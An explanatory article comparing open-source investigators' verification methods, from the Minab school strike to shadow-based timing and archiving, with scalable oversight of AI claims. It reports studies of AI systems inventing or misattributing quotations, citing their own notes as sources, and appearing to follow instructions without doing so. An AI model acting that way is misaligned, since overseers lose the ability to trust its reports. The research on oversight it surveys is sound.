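# Open-source investigators' verification methods as scalable oversight of AI claims

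## How investigators verify, and why AI output is hard to check

Open-source investigators establish facts from publicly available material, such as social media posts, satellite images, government websites and local newspapers, and show their work so that others can repeat it. Many people know the practice by the military abbreviation OSINT (open-source intelligence). Journalists and human rights groups use it mostly for events they cannot reach in person, such as air strikes. Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that aims to let people reliably judge the output of AI systems even when they could not have produced or checked it unaided. In both fields, someone has to decide whether to believe a claim, and starts out knowing less than the person or AI that made it.

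### One video from Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) compound in Minab, southern Iran, and the primary school next to it. The strike was the deadliest reported in the war, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026). On 7 March President Trump blamed Iran. Then Mehr, a semi-official Iranian news agency, released a short video of a missile coming down beside the school. The investigative collective Bellingcat was the first to analyse the video (Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero, *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*, 2026).

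Investigators start work on a video like this by stating the claim. "Iran bombed the school" is too large for one short clip to settle, so they split it into smaller questions: is the footage real and from Minab on that day, is the missile a type that only one side has, and did that side also hit the school? They could answer the first two from the clip. It could give them only a hint about the third, because it shows a large plume of smoke from the direction of the school but not the strike on it.

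Investigators save material early because platforms delete war footage that breaks their rules on violence. Once a post is deleted, as Nieman Reports observed in *Open-Source Journalism in a Wired World*, an unconvinced reader has only the journalist's word that it ever existed. The monitoring group Airwars keeps a record of one post about Minab by Ball (2026), a Bellingcat researcher, with the original address, an archived copy, the time of posting and the date of capture. Ball was correcting a different video, which was genuine but showed a school in Aybek, hundreds of miles away. The Berkeley Protocol gives human rights investigators a fuller standard for such records.

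Investigators next search for the original. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) did this with an earlier clip, of crowds outside the ruined building. The reporter took screenshots from several points in the video, ran them through Google, Bing and Yandex image searches, and found that the video had first appeared on 28 February. This guards against an old video with a new caption, but only if the search engines have indexed the old one. For the missile clip, the search led back to Mehr, a problematic source because the Iranian agency had an obvious interest in what the video showed.

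Bellingcat's researchers worked out where the clip was filmed by comparing its trees, buildings, walls, power poles and cables with satellite images by hand, a method called geolocation. NPR (2026) placed the camera in a housing development under construction across the street, and matched details such as the sign at the entrance to a clinic. Bellingcat also estimated a rough time of day from shadows in the footage to compare with the reported time of the strikes, which is called chronolocation. The team looked for signs of AI generation or editing and found none. NPR thought the clip was authentic because AI-generated videos from this war rarely contained the specific details of an obscure place and often got the physics of a missile strike wrong. Both observations describe fakes from March 2026, and a better video generator would make them weaker evidence.

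By then several newsrooms agreed. Frankel reported that the Associated Press had also geolocated the clip, and that a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles in it were consistent with satellite images. Such agreement is easy to overcount, because Bellingcat, NPR and the Associated Press separately analyzed the same video from one Iranian agency. Their agreement guards well against mapping errors but much less well against a doctored original. Strictly speaking, sources are independent only if they did not get their information from each other or from a common origin. Planet's satellite images, in which NPR had already seen damage to several buildings including the clinic, come closer to that standard. The mapping can also be less independent than it looks. The New Lines reporter counts three people who independently found the school's coordinates, but also mentions coming across someone's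 finished match on Telegram while still confirming the location, which sped up the work enormously.

Rival explanations had been circulating since the first weekend. Accounts that favour restoring Iran's monarchy blamed a failed IRGC rocket and posted a photo of the supposed launch. The photo came from Zanjan, roughly 800 miles from Minab, and showed snowcapped mountains, which aren't visible from Minab. A screenshot of an IRGC "confession" turned out to come from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. Debunking the evidence for an explanation doesn't disprove the explanation, and the magazine's headline claimed more than its article did. On 2 March the reporter still wrote that without weapon fragments or footage of the impact, the question of who carried out the strike remained open. The missile clip changed this because it showed a Tomahawk, and of the countries fighting, only the United States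 has those. Trump replied that other countries have them as well. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero found that Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands do, but none of them was in the war.

Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzales, claimed only that the missile had landed next to the school and that the school was *likely* hit in the same attack. Later videos showed that his caution was warranted. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* used shadows to place one of them between 10:30 and 11:30 in the morning and the original missile clip between 13:30 and 14:30, so the school appears to have been in ruins before the missile in the original clip arrived. One of the new videos shows an impact in the area around the school, but another damaged building stood about 100 metres away, and Bellingcat could not determine which of the two the missile struck. It also could not verify where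 Iranian officials had found the Tomahawk fragments they photographed. The munitions archive OSMP notes in its entry on *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran* that The New York Times included the same caveat in its own story.

The last step is for investigators to publish their working. Nieman Reports says they hope readers with the same materials can follow the same steps and reach the same conclusion. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said on 10 March that open sources were not the place to determine what had happened. Bellingcat says the New York Times and Reuters have since reported that the US military's own preliminary investigation found a US strike likely. In July, Frankel wrote that the full story was still unknown.

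### Where the methods came from

Much of this work began with hobbyists. In *Building expertise through UGC verification*, Higgins describes trying in 2011 to find out whether Libyan rebels had taken the small town of Tiji. A video showed a tank on a wide road beside a mosque. The satellite map showed one major road with one mosque on it, and the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall all matched the footage. He had not thought of using satellite maps this way before. He founded Bellingcat in 2014. Nieman Reports groups it with Storyful, a company that has verified social media posts for newsrooms since 2010, and Forensic Architecture, a collective founded that same year that investigates human rights violations. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the BBC later built their own teams, and Amnesty International and the International Criminal Court also adopted the methods.

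Higgins's account is a chapter of the *Verification Handbook*, a free manual in which practitioners explain their techniques through cases. In *Turning OSINV inside the machine*, Di Salvo (2026) calls the 2020 edition, edited by Craig Silverman, the canonical text of the practitioner literature. This is a craft literature, written by people who learned what worked by doing it and checking each other's results.

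### Overseeing a system that knows more than its checker

AI developers rely on human judgments in both training and testing. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and the training process adjusts the model towards the kinds of answers they rated highly. In testing, people's ratings help developers decide whether a model is accurate or safe enough. Both uses assume that the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. When they cannot, a convincing mistake earns a high rating, and training makes such mistakes more likely.

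Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep human judgment useful even when AI systems surpass human capabilities in particular domains. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer the term "amplified oversight", which they define as using AI to amplify people's ability to oversee AI, even in those domains. They discuss two methods. The first gives the human rater an AI assistant that points out flaws in an answer or takes over part of the rating. The second has people and AI raters work separately, then combines their judgments according to which is likely to be more reliable in each case.

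Testing such a method is difficult because if the checker cannot recognise the right answer, the experimenter may not be able to either. The usual solution is an experiment called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues (2022) turned into a research programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts understand the task but lack some skill or knowledge they would need to do it reliably or to oversee the model, while the experts can do both. The non-experts use the oversight method being tested to try to get good results from the model without the experts' help, and the experimenter then scores them against the experts' judgment. In Bowman and colleagues' first trial, the method was just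 conversation with the model, which worked "imperfectly but surprisingly well" on two hard question-answering tasks.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to "vibe coding", in which users describe the software they want in plain language and an AI system writes it. The user is the weak supervisor, and an expert who takes no part in the writing evaluates the result. The measure of success is how close the user's supervision comes to what an expert's would have achieved. An experiment that Sophie Bridgers described in the talk *Scalable Oversight* is closer to investigators' work. Her team built an AI fact-checker that searches for evidence and writes a report for human raters. The raters are worse at fact-checking than the assistant, which is worse than professional fact-checkers. The team compares the raters' accuracy with and without the report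 and checks, among other things, whether raters accept the assistant's mistakes. Bridgers had no concrete results to share at the time of the talk.

Many current models don't always admit when they don't know something, which gives checkers much more to do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual questions, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The paper defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong guesses, as opposed to declined answers, among the questions the model does not know the answer to. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

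GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate is the share of the questions it didn't get right on which it guessed wrongly, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on 11% of the rest, which makes about five wrong answers per hundred questions. A model with the same knowledge that guessed as readily as Astra would give about 25, and three in ten of the answers it offered would be false. Astra knows more than Carbon, so its own share of false answers should be somewhat lower. The benchmark also tests recall without search tools, and a model that can look things up may do better. The spread between 4% and 59% still matters to a checker, because it affects how far a confident tone can be trusted, which is a good deal for some of these systems and very little for others.

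### How far the likeness goes

Investigators and AI checkers both judge claims whose origin they did not witness. There is some evidence that investigators can do this well. When a missile hit a shopping mall in the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk in June 2022, Bellingcat's staff used only public material and reached the same conclusions as reporters who visited the site. Someone from Bellingcat wrote the account in Nieman Reports, and one success shows little about how often the method fails, but comparing the results with those of people on the ground is the right sort of test. Applying the approach to AI raises three difficulties.

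A missile leaves fragments, a damaged roof and a shadow at a particular angle, all of which exist whether or not anyone is honest about them. An AI claim may leave no physical trace. If a model reports what a court ruling says, a checker can at least read the ruling. If it reports that it read a whole file before answering, the checker may have only that statement to go on. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) tested a similar problem by asking ten volunteers to read 29 matched pairs of AI sessions and judge, from the text alone, whether the AI had really followed its instructions or only appeared to. By majority vote, they correctly identified none of the 15 compliant responses. Their agreement with one another was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The study was small and deliberately hard, but it suggests that checkers, like investigators, should demand the log of what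 the system did as a kind of trace.

An investigator can get a second opinion from someone who learned the facts another way. An AI assistant asked to check an AI's claim may have learned from much the same text as the AI that made it, or may even be the same model, so it may share the error. Their agreement would then be no more independent than two newspapers running the same agency's story. An assistant that searches for sources, like the one Bridgers's team built, brings in some outside evidence, but it still chooses what to look for and how to interpret it. Experimenters would have to measure how often the assistant and the model make the same errors for each pairing.

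The volume of AI output is also far larger. A simple-looking geolocation can take paid staff hours or even days, according to Nieman Reports. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes an AI system that reviewed all 22,977 papers at a scientific conference in less than a day, or about 16 a minute. Authors and committee members who responded to a survey preferred these reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, among other things, though the survey measured only their impressions. Spending one hour verifying each review would take one person more than eleven years of full-time work, so anyone who borrows the investigators' workflow has to choose which few claims to verify.

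Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole workflow as an oversight method, in which checkers take AI claims through every step and experts already know the answers. Di Salvo describes how the non-profit AI Forensics traced several hundred automated TikTok accounts that were publishing AI-made posts, but that work did not test whether the methods make an ordinary checker more accurate. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) finds a related gap in the research on AI-assisted fact-checking. Most studies measure the AI system alone, belief in the one claim being corrected, or the joint performance of person and machine while the person has the AI's help. They do not establish how people handle new claims later. This is a large gap for the investigators' workflow, because checkers would have to learn it and then use it on claims nobody has seen before.

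## Tracing a claim to its source and keeping the record

Most claims reach a checker second-hand, as a reposted video or an AI summary of a page that was itself a summary. Before investigators judge such a claim, they find the earliest version they can and save it in a form that others can inspect. The fullest written standard for this work is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted online material to hold up in court, so some requirements are stricter than a newsroom needs.

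### From a repost to a saved copy

Once they have stated the claim, investigators separate what they know from what they assume. They then trace the claim back by following the links in each repost and, for a video, running image searches like those in the Minab case. OHCHR wants a log of the search terms and engines that led to relevant material, though not of every result. It also prefers the phrase "first copy found online" to "first copy online", because someone may have deleted an earlier post or the video may have circulated in a private chat group first.

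Investigators next read the metadata, which is information stored with a file, such as when and sometimes where a photo was taken. Platforms often strip out metadata or re-encode the file during upload, and any that remains then describes the platform's new file rather than the original. People can also edit metadata, so investigators compare it with what the picture shows.

Investigators then save the page. OHCHR's minimum for evidence in court is the web address, the page's HTML code and a full-page screen capture with the date and time. It recommends also saving embedded videos and images, metadata, relevant comments and details about the uploader. The record should show who collected the material, from which IP address and at what time, by an accurate clock.

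Finally, the investigator computes a hash of each file, a short string that a program calculates from all of the file's contents. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Anyone can recompute the hash years later, and if it matches the recorded one, the file has almost certainly not changed. A match is no evidence that the file was genuine when the investigator saved it. Hashes are also a poor way to find reposts, because a platform that compresses a video changes its hash.

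A sceptical reader may suspect the investigator of doctoring the file before hashing it. An outside archive helps because it fetches the page itself, but archives have become less dependable in 2026. Wikipedia banned one of the best known, Archive.today, in February. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports that editors had found evidence that its operator altered saved pages to discredit a blogger. Publishers are also blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to keep their articles away from AI companies. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*, reports that 241 sites block it, including 23 news organisations. It therefore makes sense to keep one's own hashed copy as well as a copy in at least one outside archive.

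*Guidelines for Public Interest OSINT Investigations* (2023), written by a group of practitioners, recommends an accurate record of every step, a research log in which analysts note dilemmas and possible bias, and a confidence level for each finding. The log should be detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the check. For a Telegram post, that means recording the channel, the address of the post, the time of capture and the hash, rather than just "Found on Telegram".

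### Custody and verification

Investigators account for a file through its chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held it, when they held it and what they did with it. OHCHR tells investigators to keep an untouched evidentiary copy and do all their analysis on separate working copies, documenting every change. It repeats IT specialists' usual advice to keep three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different place, and suggests rehashing random samples to catch files that have decayed. Files must also stay findable and readable, which may require moving them to new hardware before the old kind disappears. According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, courts may admit material with an imperfect chain of custody, but a strong chain increases the weight that judges give the material.

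OHCHR divides verification into an analysis of the source, the file and the content, and wants investigators to compare the results:

- **Source:** Who made or first posted the item? Investigators look at the account's posting history, its funding and its ties to the parties. They also ask how specific the claim is and how soon after the event the source made it. An unknown author is a drawback but not a fatal one, since there are other ways to authenticate an item.
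- **File:** Has anyone altered it? The evidence here is the metadata, the code of the web page and, if necessary, a forensic examination.
- **Content:** Does what the item shows or states fit with facts that anyone can check, such as the weather that day or the position of a building? Investigators also look for gaps and contradictions, and for outside evidence that agrees.

An item can pass one of these tests and fail another. People shared a video of the school in Aybek as footage of Minab. Nobody had doctored the video, so examining the file would not have shown that it was mislabeled, but identifying the location did.

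### Bellingcat's seven errors

Bellingcat's *OSHIT*, published by three of its researchers in April 2024, lists seven mistakes they kept seeing in other people's work. The list is based on experience and doesn't count how often each mistake occurs, so it can't show which is most common. Three of the seven concern tracing a claim to its source or keeping a record.

One mistake in open-source research is failing to give the original source. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many "OSINT aggregator" accounts gained large followings on Twitter by reposting videos from Telegram, often without a link. This made the first upload hard to find. A link could also have led to a time or place that the repost had lost, because Telegram is one of the few platforms that keep metadata. Bellingcat accepts that researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold a link, for example when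 it would send readers to a hateful account.

Another mistake is failing to archive. Pages vanish when an owner stops paying for the domain, a website reorganises its addresses, or a user or moderator deletes content. Bellingcat recommended using outside archives, with screenshots as a last resort, and warned that these archives often fail to save videos and posts from several social networks. It named Archive.today as one of the two most trustworthy, but an archive's reliability also needs checking from time to time.

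The third is editing footage. Aggregators add watermarks to videos, which makes image searches less reliable, and they trim clips, join them or add music. After a gunman shot the Colombian journalist Abelardo Liz, Bellingcat used the sound in the footage to work out where the gunfire came from. Added music would have destroyed that evidence. People who edit a clip rarely know which part someone will need later, which is a good reason to keep an untouched evidentiary copy even outside court.

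The remaining four are errors of judgment. Researchers let support for a cause bias their findings. They lack context, as when baseball fans took a private flight from California to Toronto as proof that the player Shohei Ohtani was about to change teams, though the passenger was a Canadian businessman. They misread their tools, and in one case mistook clouds in a satellite image for missile craters. They also rush to be first, which has led amateurs to name innocent people as attackers.

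### Why copies are not corroboration

When investigators trace five reports back to one original, the evidence for the claim shrinks far more than it may seem. Suppose each report is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. One such report multiplies the odds of the claim (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by 4. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 4^5 = 1,024, but five reports that only repeat one original multiply them by 4.

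If a claim starts with odds of 1 to 100 and each of five independent reports multiplies the odds by 4, the odds rise to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. But if four of the reports come from outlets that repeat whatever they read, those outlets would have copied the first report whether or not it was true. Their copies leave the odds unchanged, so only the first report counts as evidence, and the claim has a probability of about 4%.

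Real outlets fall somewhere in between because some check before they copy. Suppose an outlet republishes every true report but rejects one false report in five. Its copy is then 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Four such outlets, checking independently, multiply the odds by 1.25^4, or about 2.4. This raises the total from 4 to just under 10, still far below 1,024. A second original report would have added more than the four copies, since two independent reports multiply the odds by 16.

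Nobody knows the true multiplier for a given newspaper or Telegram channel, so investigators can't use this to calculate real figures. But it does show that their time is better spent finding one more separate origin than many more repetitions. The same goes for the links under an AI answer, which may lead to many pages that all took their information from the same place.

### What a quotation and a link give the checker

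An AI assistant could borrow the investigators' habits by attaching to every sentence it writes a word-for-word quotation from the source and a link to an archived copy of the page. The quotation would show the checker which part of a long page the assistant was citing, and the archived copy would not change between the writing and the checking. A simple program could also confirm that the quotation appears on the page, without any AI or judgment.

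That test would catch mistakes that AI assistants actually make. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated the answers. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When the BBC asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity altered one quotation and apparently invented two more, all with links to BBC articles. A text search would have flagged all three, though it would have missed ChatGPT's answer about the Ukraine minerals deal, which quoted a minister's words correctly but attributed them to President Zelensky.

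A genuine quotation may also fail to support the sentence that cites it, because sentences usually make several claims at once. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a Wikimedia researcher counted an average of 4.5 parts per sentence in the first fifty he examined. One sentence stated that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. A source could confirm the label but not the year, or confirm both but not that the band was among the first.

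Selective quotation is harder to detect. An assistant can quote one page accurately and ignore five that disagree, or cut a sentence off just before its qualification. A checker can find the missing qualification in the archived page, but would have to run a new search to find the other five pages.

The page itself may also be a bad source. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact. It also credited a claim to a Wikipedia page that it did not link to. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article, so readers without a subscription could not trace it further. Even an exact quotation from Wikipedia would have proved only that the page contained the sentence. Weak pages are common in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The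 Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that among 5,380 cited sources, Facebook was the second most common and Reddit the fourth.

Worse, an AI may have written the cited page. The quotation would be exact and the link would work, but the source could be another model's guess. The studies of citation accuracy below test whether a page supports a sentence, not who or what wrote the page, so they don't measure how often this happens.

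### How often AI citations support their sentences

Researchers measure the quality of an AI answer's citations in several ways, and the same answer can score well on one measure and badly on another. *DeepTRACE* (2025) gives the example of an answer with seven citations, four of which lead to a source that supports the statement. Its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources it lists could have provided ten supporting citations, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Other researchers measure citation recall, the share of statements needing a citation that have a supporting one.

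The broadcasters counted whole answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of 2,709, including answers with no sources. Gemini had such problems in 72% of its answers, and the other three assistants in 24% or less. The raters worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use their journalism, and they had asked the assistants to use those organisations' own material where possible. Both factors applied to all four assistants, so neither easily explains such a large gap between Gemini and the others.

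Measured citation accuracy varies widely for research reports, for which an AI searches the web many times and writes several pages. On the benchmark *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), it ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models and reported much lower figures. The links of the 11 commercial models worked at least 94% of the time, and at least 80% of the cited pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. Part of the difference may arise because Onweller and colleagues applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Many readers would understand the citation that way, but it is a strict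 way to score a model.

They also varied how much searching the models could do. GPT-5.4's citations supported 79% of its statements when it could make at most two tool calls (searches and similar actions), but only 17% when it could make up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from 80% to 58%. In both cases, more than 92% of the links still worked and led to relevant pages. So a checker who only confirms that a link leads to a page on the right subject learns very little about whether the page supports the statement.

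In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for where the errors enter in three open-source research systems. In these systems, several AI agents search, take notes and pass them to a main agent that writes the report. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Only 4% to 6% of the passages that AI-Q and MS-Agent copied directly from a page were misleading out of context. When AI-Q summarised several pages together, 62% of the sentences had a mistake. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of a source, which an investigator would call a broken chain of custody.

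Hirsch and colleagues tested a remedy for this by giving AI-Q's main agent the copied passages instead of the notes. The share of correct citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The recall gain could be due to chance, since each recall figure has a standard error of about four points. An AI judge did the scoring, and in a separate check its verdicts exactly matched those of human annotators on 76% of sentences. The result is modest but supports keeping the source's own words for as long as possible.

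An answer can be correct even if its cited sources don't support it. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of Google's AI Overviews on factual questions, which the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. Of 1,609 answers, 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the cited sources. On a matched set of 158 questions, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Oumi, which builds tools for checking claims, counted only the passages that Google's links pointed to, so it would have missed support elsewhere on a page. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

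Tracing these numbers back also reveals a small error in The Decoder's report, which said that the share of *correct* answers with incomplete support rose from 37% to 56%. In Webb's diagram, those are shares of *all* answers. As shares of correct answers, the figures are about 42% and 60%.

People also cite badly. The Wikimedia researcher checked 51 citations that newcomers, with fewer than ten edits each, had added to Wikipedia in December 2025. About 30% fully supported the sentence, 25% supported part of it and 25% did not support it. The rest led to pages in other languages or pages he could not read. Wikipedia as a whole is probably much better, since these editors were new and another volunteer found far fewer unsupported claims in a different sample. The AI figures don't cover this autumn's models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which may also be better than the models tested.

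A practical limit on all such checking is that the checker may be unable to read the source. In the Wikimedia work log, almost half of the newcomers' citations could not be checked automatically because they had no link, the website blocked the program, or the text was behind a paywall. An assistant that saved each page as it read it would avoid some of these problems, but it could not share a copy of every page with the checker. The publishers now blocking the Wayback Machine also include some whose articles a checker would most want to see.

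## Matching details of a claim against the world

A video's caption can be false even when there is a perfect record of where the video came from. To test the caption, investigators compare the video with things its uploader could not control, such as the layout of a street or the height of the sun. They have also found ways to give some of this work to people without their training. Researchers who study how to check AI output are trying to do much the same with written claims.

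### From clues to coordinates

*Geolocation Methods*, by the pseudonymous investigator M_osint, divides geolocation into four stages: collecting clues, deciding which one to start from, searching, and checking the result. If the check fails, the investigator starts again with whatever the failed attempt revealed.

In one of M_osint's cases, a Facebook video from June 2020 showed Egyptian armoured vehicles on a highway, supposedly on their way to Tobruk in Libya. The best clue was a petrol station with a blue sign, because it was a fixed landmark. The sign was too blurred to read, but photos of Egyptian petrol stations matched it to the Co-op chain. Following the caption, investigators searched the coastal road to Libya and found about 12 Co-op stations. The one near the village of Ras Hajjaj had the right surroundings, with a building before the station and a half-finished building and empty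 land after it. It is about 250 kilometres from the border, so the video did not show Egyptian vehicles in Libya. It also doesn't establish whether they were going there, because they were facing west but Egypt's western army camps are in the same area.

An investigator who checks only the name on a sign can place an event in the wrong part of a city. Another of M_osint's pictures showed a building with a board reading "Badrawy Hospital". Google Maps listed a hospital of that name in the Smouha district of Alexandria, but photos of its front looked nothing like the picture. A second branch, in Sidi Beshr, had no photos on the map, but Google's street-level imagery showed the same facade as the picture. A search for that branch then brought up news of a fire there in June 2020.

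When an image has no sign to search for, people narrow down its location step by step. *An Exploratory Study of Human Performance in Image Geolocation Tasks*, by Mehta, North and Luther, observed nine experienced players of the online game GeoGuessr and six novices as they worked out where street-level images came from. Most started with a continent or group of countries, then narrowed it to a country, a city and a street. The experienced players used what they already knew about scripts, road signs and which side people drive on, while the novices turned almost at once to a search engine. The experienced players' guesses were off by 28 kilometres on average, compared with 286 for the novices. One novice became convinced that a scene in Nevada was in Colorado, then misread a sign for Route 401 as Route 40, which runs through Colorado. The best protection against this kind of mistake is to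 check a candidate place against details that weren't used to choose it.

If the clues don't narrow the region enough, investigators draw the scene as it would look from above, with its roads, building outlines and open spaces, and scan satellite images for a match. Drawing this from a ground-level photo takes practice, and even an expert's search may fail.

The last stage is to confirm the match. *Investigative geolocation*, a tutorial from the European Broadcasting Union, tells journalists to measure distances between objects, such as a lamppost and a traffic signal, and compare them with the satellite image. It also tells them to use at least two mapping sources and to check old photos to make sure that a building already stood there at the time of the event.

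Investigators need to match several features because any one feature usually occurs in many places. Suppose the search area has 200 possible squares and one in ten contains a building with a curved roof. That feature leaves about 20 squares. If one in ten squares has a footbridge, and footbridges are no more common near curved roofs, about two squares remain. A third feature that is equally common and independent of the others leaves 0.2 wrong squares on average, so a square with all three is probably the right one. This calculation fails when features tend to occur together. For example, matching street lamps and kerbs may both just mean that the same council built the road.

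### Telling the time from a shadow

Once investigators know the place and the date, they can estimate the time from the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. For an upright object on level ground:

tan(sun elevation) = object height ÷ shadow length

Investigators can measure an object and its shadow on a screen in any unit, because only the ratio of the two lengths matters. Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) uses a still from a video of people watching an air strike on Zabid, Yemen, on 12 May 2015. A man measures 5.67 cm and his shadow 9.84 cm. The ratio, 5.67 ÷ 9.84 = 0.576, is the tangent of about 30°, so the sun was about 30° above the horizon. SunCalc, a website that models the sun's position for any place and date, puts the sun at that angle in Zabid at 16:14. The sun also passes through 30° in the morning, so the investigator has to check which way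 the shadow points.

At 16:14 the shadow is 1.74 times the man's height. Fifteen minutes earlier it would be 1.51 times, and fifteen minutes later 2.02 times. An error of 10% in measuring the shadow would therefore shift the estimated time by about ten minutes. Around midday outside the tropics, when the sun's elevation hardly changes, the same error can shift it by more than an hour. Investigators do better to report a range of times than a single minute.

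The method also requires that the object and its shadow lie roughly at right angles to the camera, that the ground is level and that the lens has not distorted the picture much. Bellingcat's author tried it on a photo he had taken in Jerusalem and got 09:37, while his camera had recorded 09:43. This result comes from a single photo taken in good conditions. Bellingcat's *Suncalc*, a guide to the website, attributes most of the inaccuracy to users' measurements, since the model of the sun is very accurate.

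Shadows are much better for rejecting a place than for finding one. SunCalc needs a location, so an investigator who knows only the time and date has to test one guess after another. Bellingcat's *Shadow Finder* describes a tool that maps every point on Earth where a shadow of a given ratio could fall at that moment. The result is a ring, with a band around it for a 20% error. For the Zabid ratio, the ring would lie about 6,700 kilometres from the point directly beneath the sun. An investigator could not search the whole ring, but could use it to reject a proposed location far outside the band within a minute.

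### Slow to find, quick to check

Finding a place may take days, while checking a proposed place usually takes minutes. A reader who doubts that the convoy passed Ras Hajjaj can check one petrol station, using its coordinates and a list of the features that match, without searching the others. This is why it is so useful for investigators to publish their working, and it is the main reason to think their methods could help with AI. A person who could never have found an answer may still be able to tell whether it is right if the AI shows them where to look.

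The size of the gap depends on the claim. A checker can quickly confirm "The contract allows early termination" if the AI names the clause, but has to read the whole contract to confirm "Nothing in the contract allows early termination". Similarly, geolocators can't be sure that a place isn't in a search area until they have looked everywhere in it. In mathematics, a program can check even a very long proof if its author has written it in a formal language, but few other fields have anything like that. An AI report is full of statements such as "no later study contradicts this", which take about as much work to check as the original search took.

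### What novices can do with an aerial diagram

*Supporting Image Geolocation with Diagramming and Crowdsourcing* (Kohler, Purviance and Luther, 2017) tested whether untrained people could take over part of the satellite search. Each of its two experiments used 540 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform. Each worker saw a picture of one of three scenes, in Brasília, Charlotte or Los Angeles, and a satellite map divided into 16 squares, one of which contained the scene. The worker marked every square as "Yes / Maybe" or "No".

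The researchers then put the workers into random groups of three and kept a square if at least one of the three had said yes. They chose this rule after pilot studies in which individual workers varied greatly. It suits a search because an expert can check a wrong square in little time, but the rest of the search will fail if the right one has been thrown out.

The first experiment compared aerial diagrams with different amounts of detail. When the diagram showed only streets and paths, 91.7% of groups kept the right square, and the groups kept 64% of the wrong squares. Adding building outlines and road markings changed these figures to 98.3% and 42%. Adding trees, parking spaces and details of buildings as well changed them to 91.7% and 51%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the results only suggest that a medium level of detail is best.

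In the second experiment, workers saw the medium diagram, a ground-level photo of the scene, or both. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed anything from the diagrams that the photo didn't show. The last two columns of the table give the rates a single worker would need to produce the group results if workers made mistakes independently.

| Workers saw | Groups that kept the right square | Wrong squares kept | One worker says yes to the right square | One worker says yes to a wrong square |
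|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram only | 98.3% | 51% | 74% | 21% |
| Diagram and photo | 90% | 48% | 54% | 20% |
| Photo only | 78.3% | 47% | 40% | 19% |

If each worker spots the right square with probability p, all three miss it with probability (1 − p)³, so the group keeps it with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. Setting this to 0.983 gives (1 − p)³ = 0.017, so 1 − p is about 0.26 and p is about 74%. The group is more reliable than a single worker because it keeps the right square if any of the three spots it.

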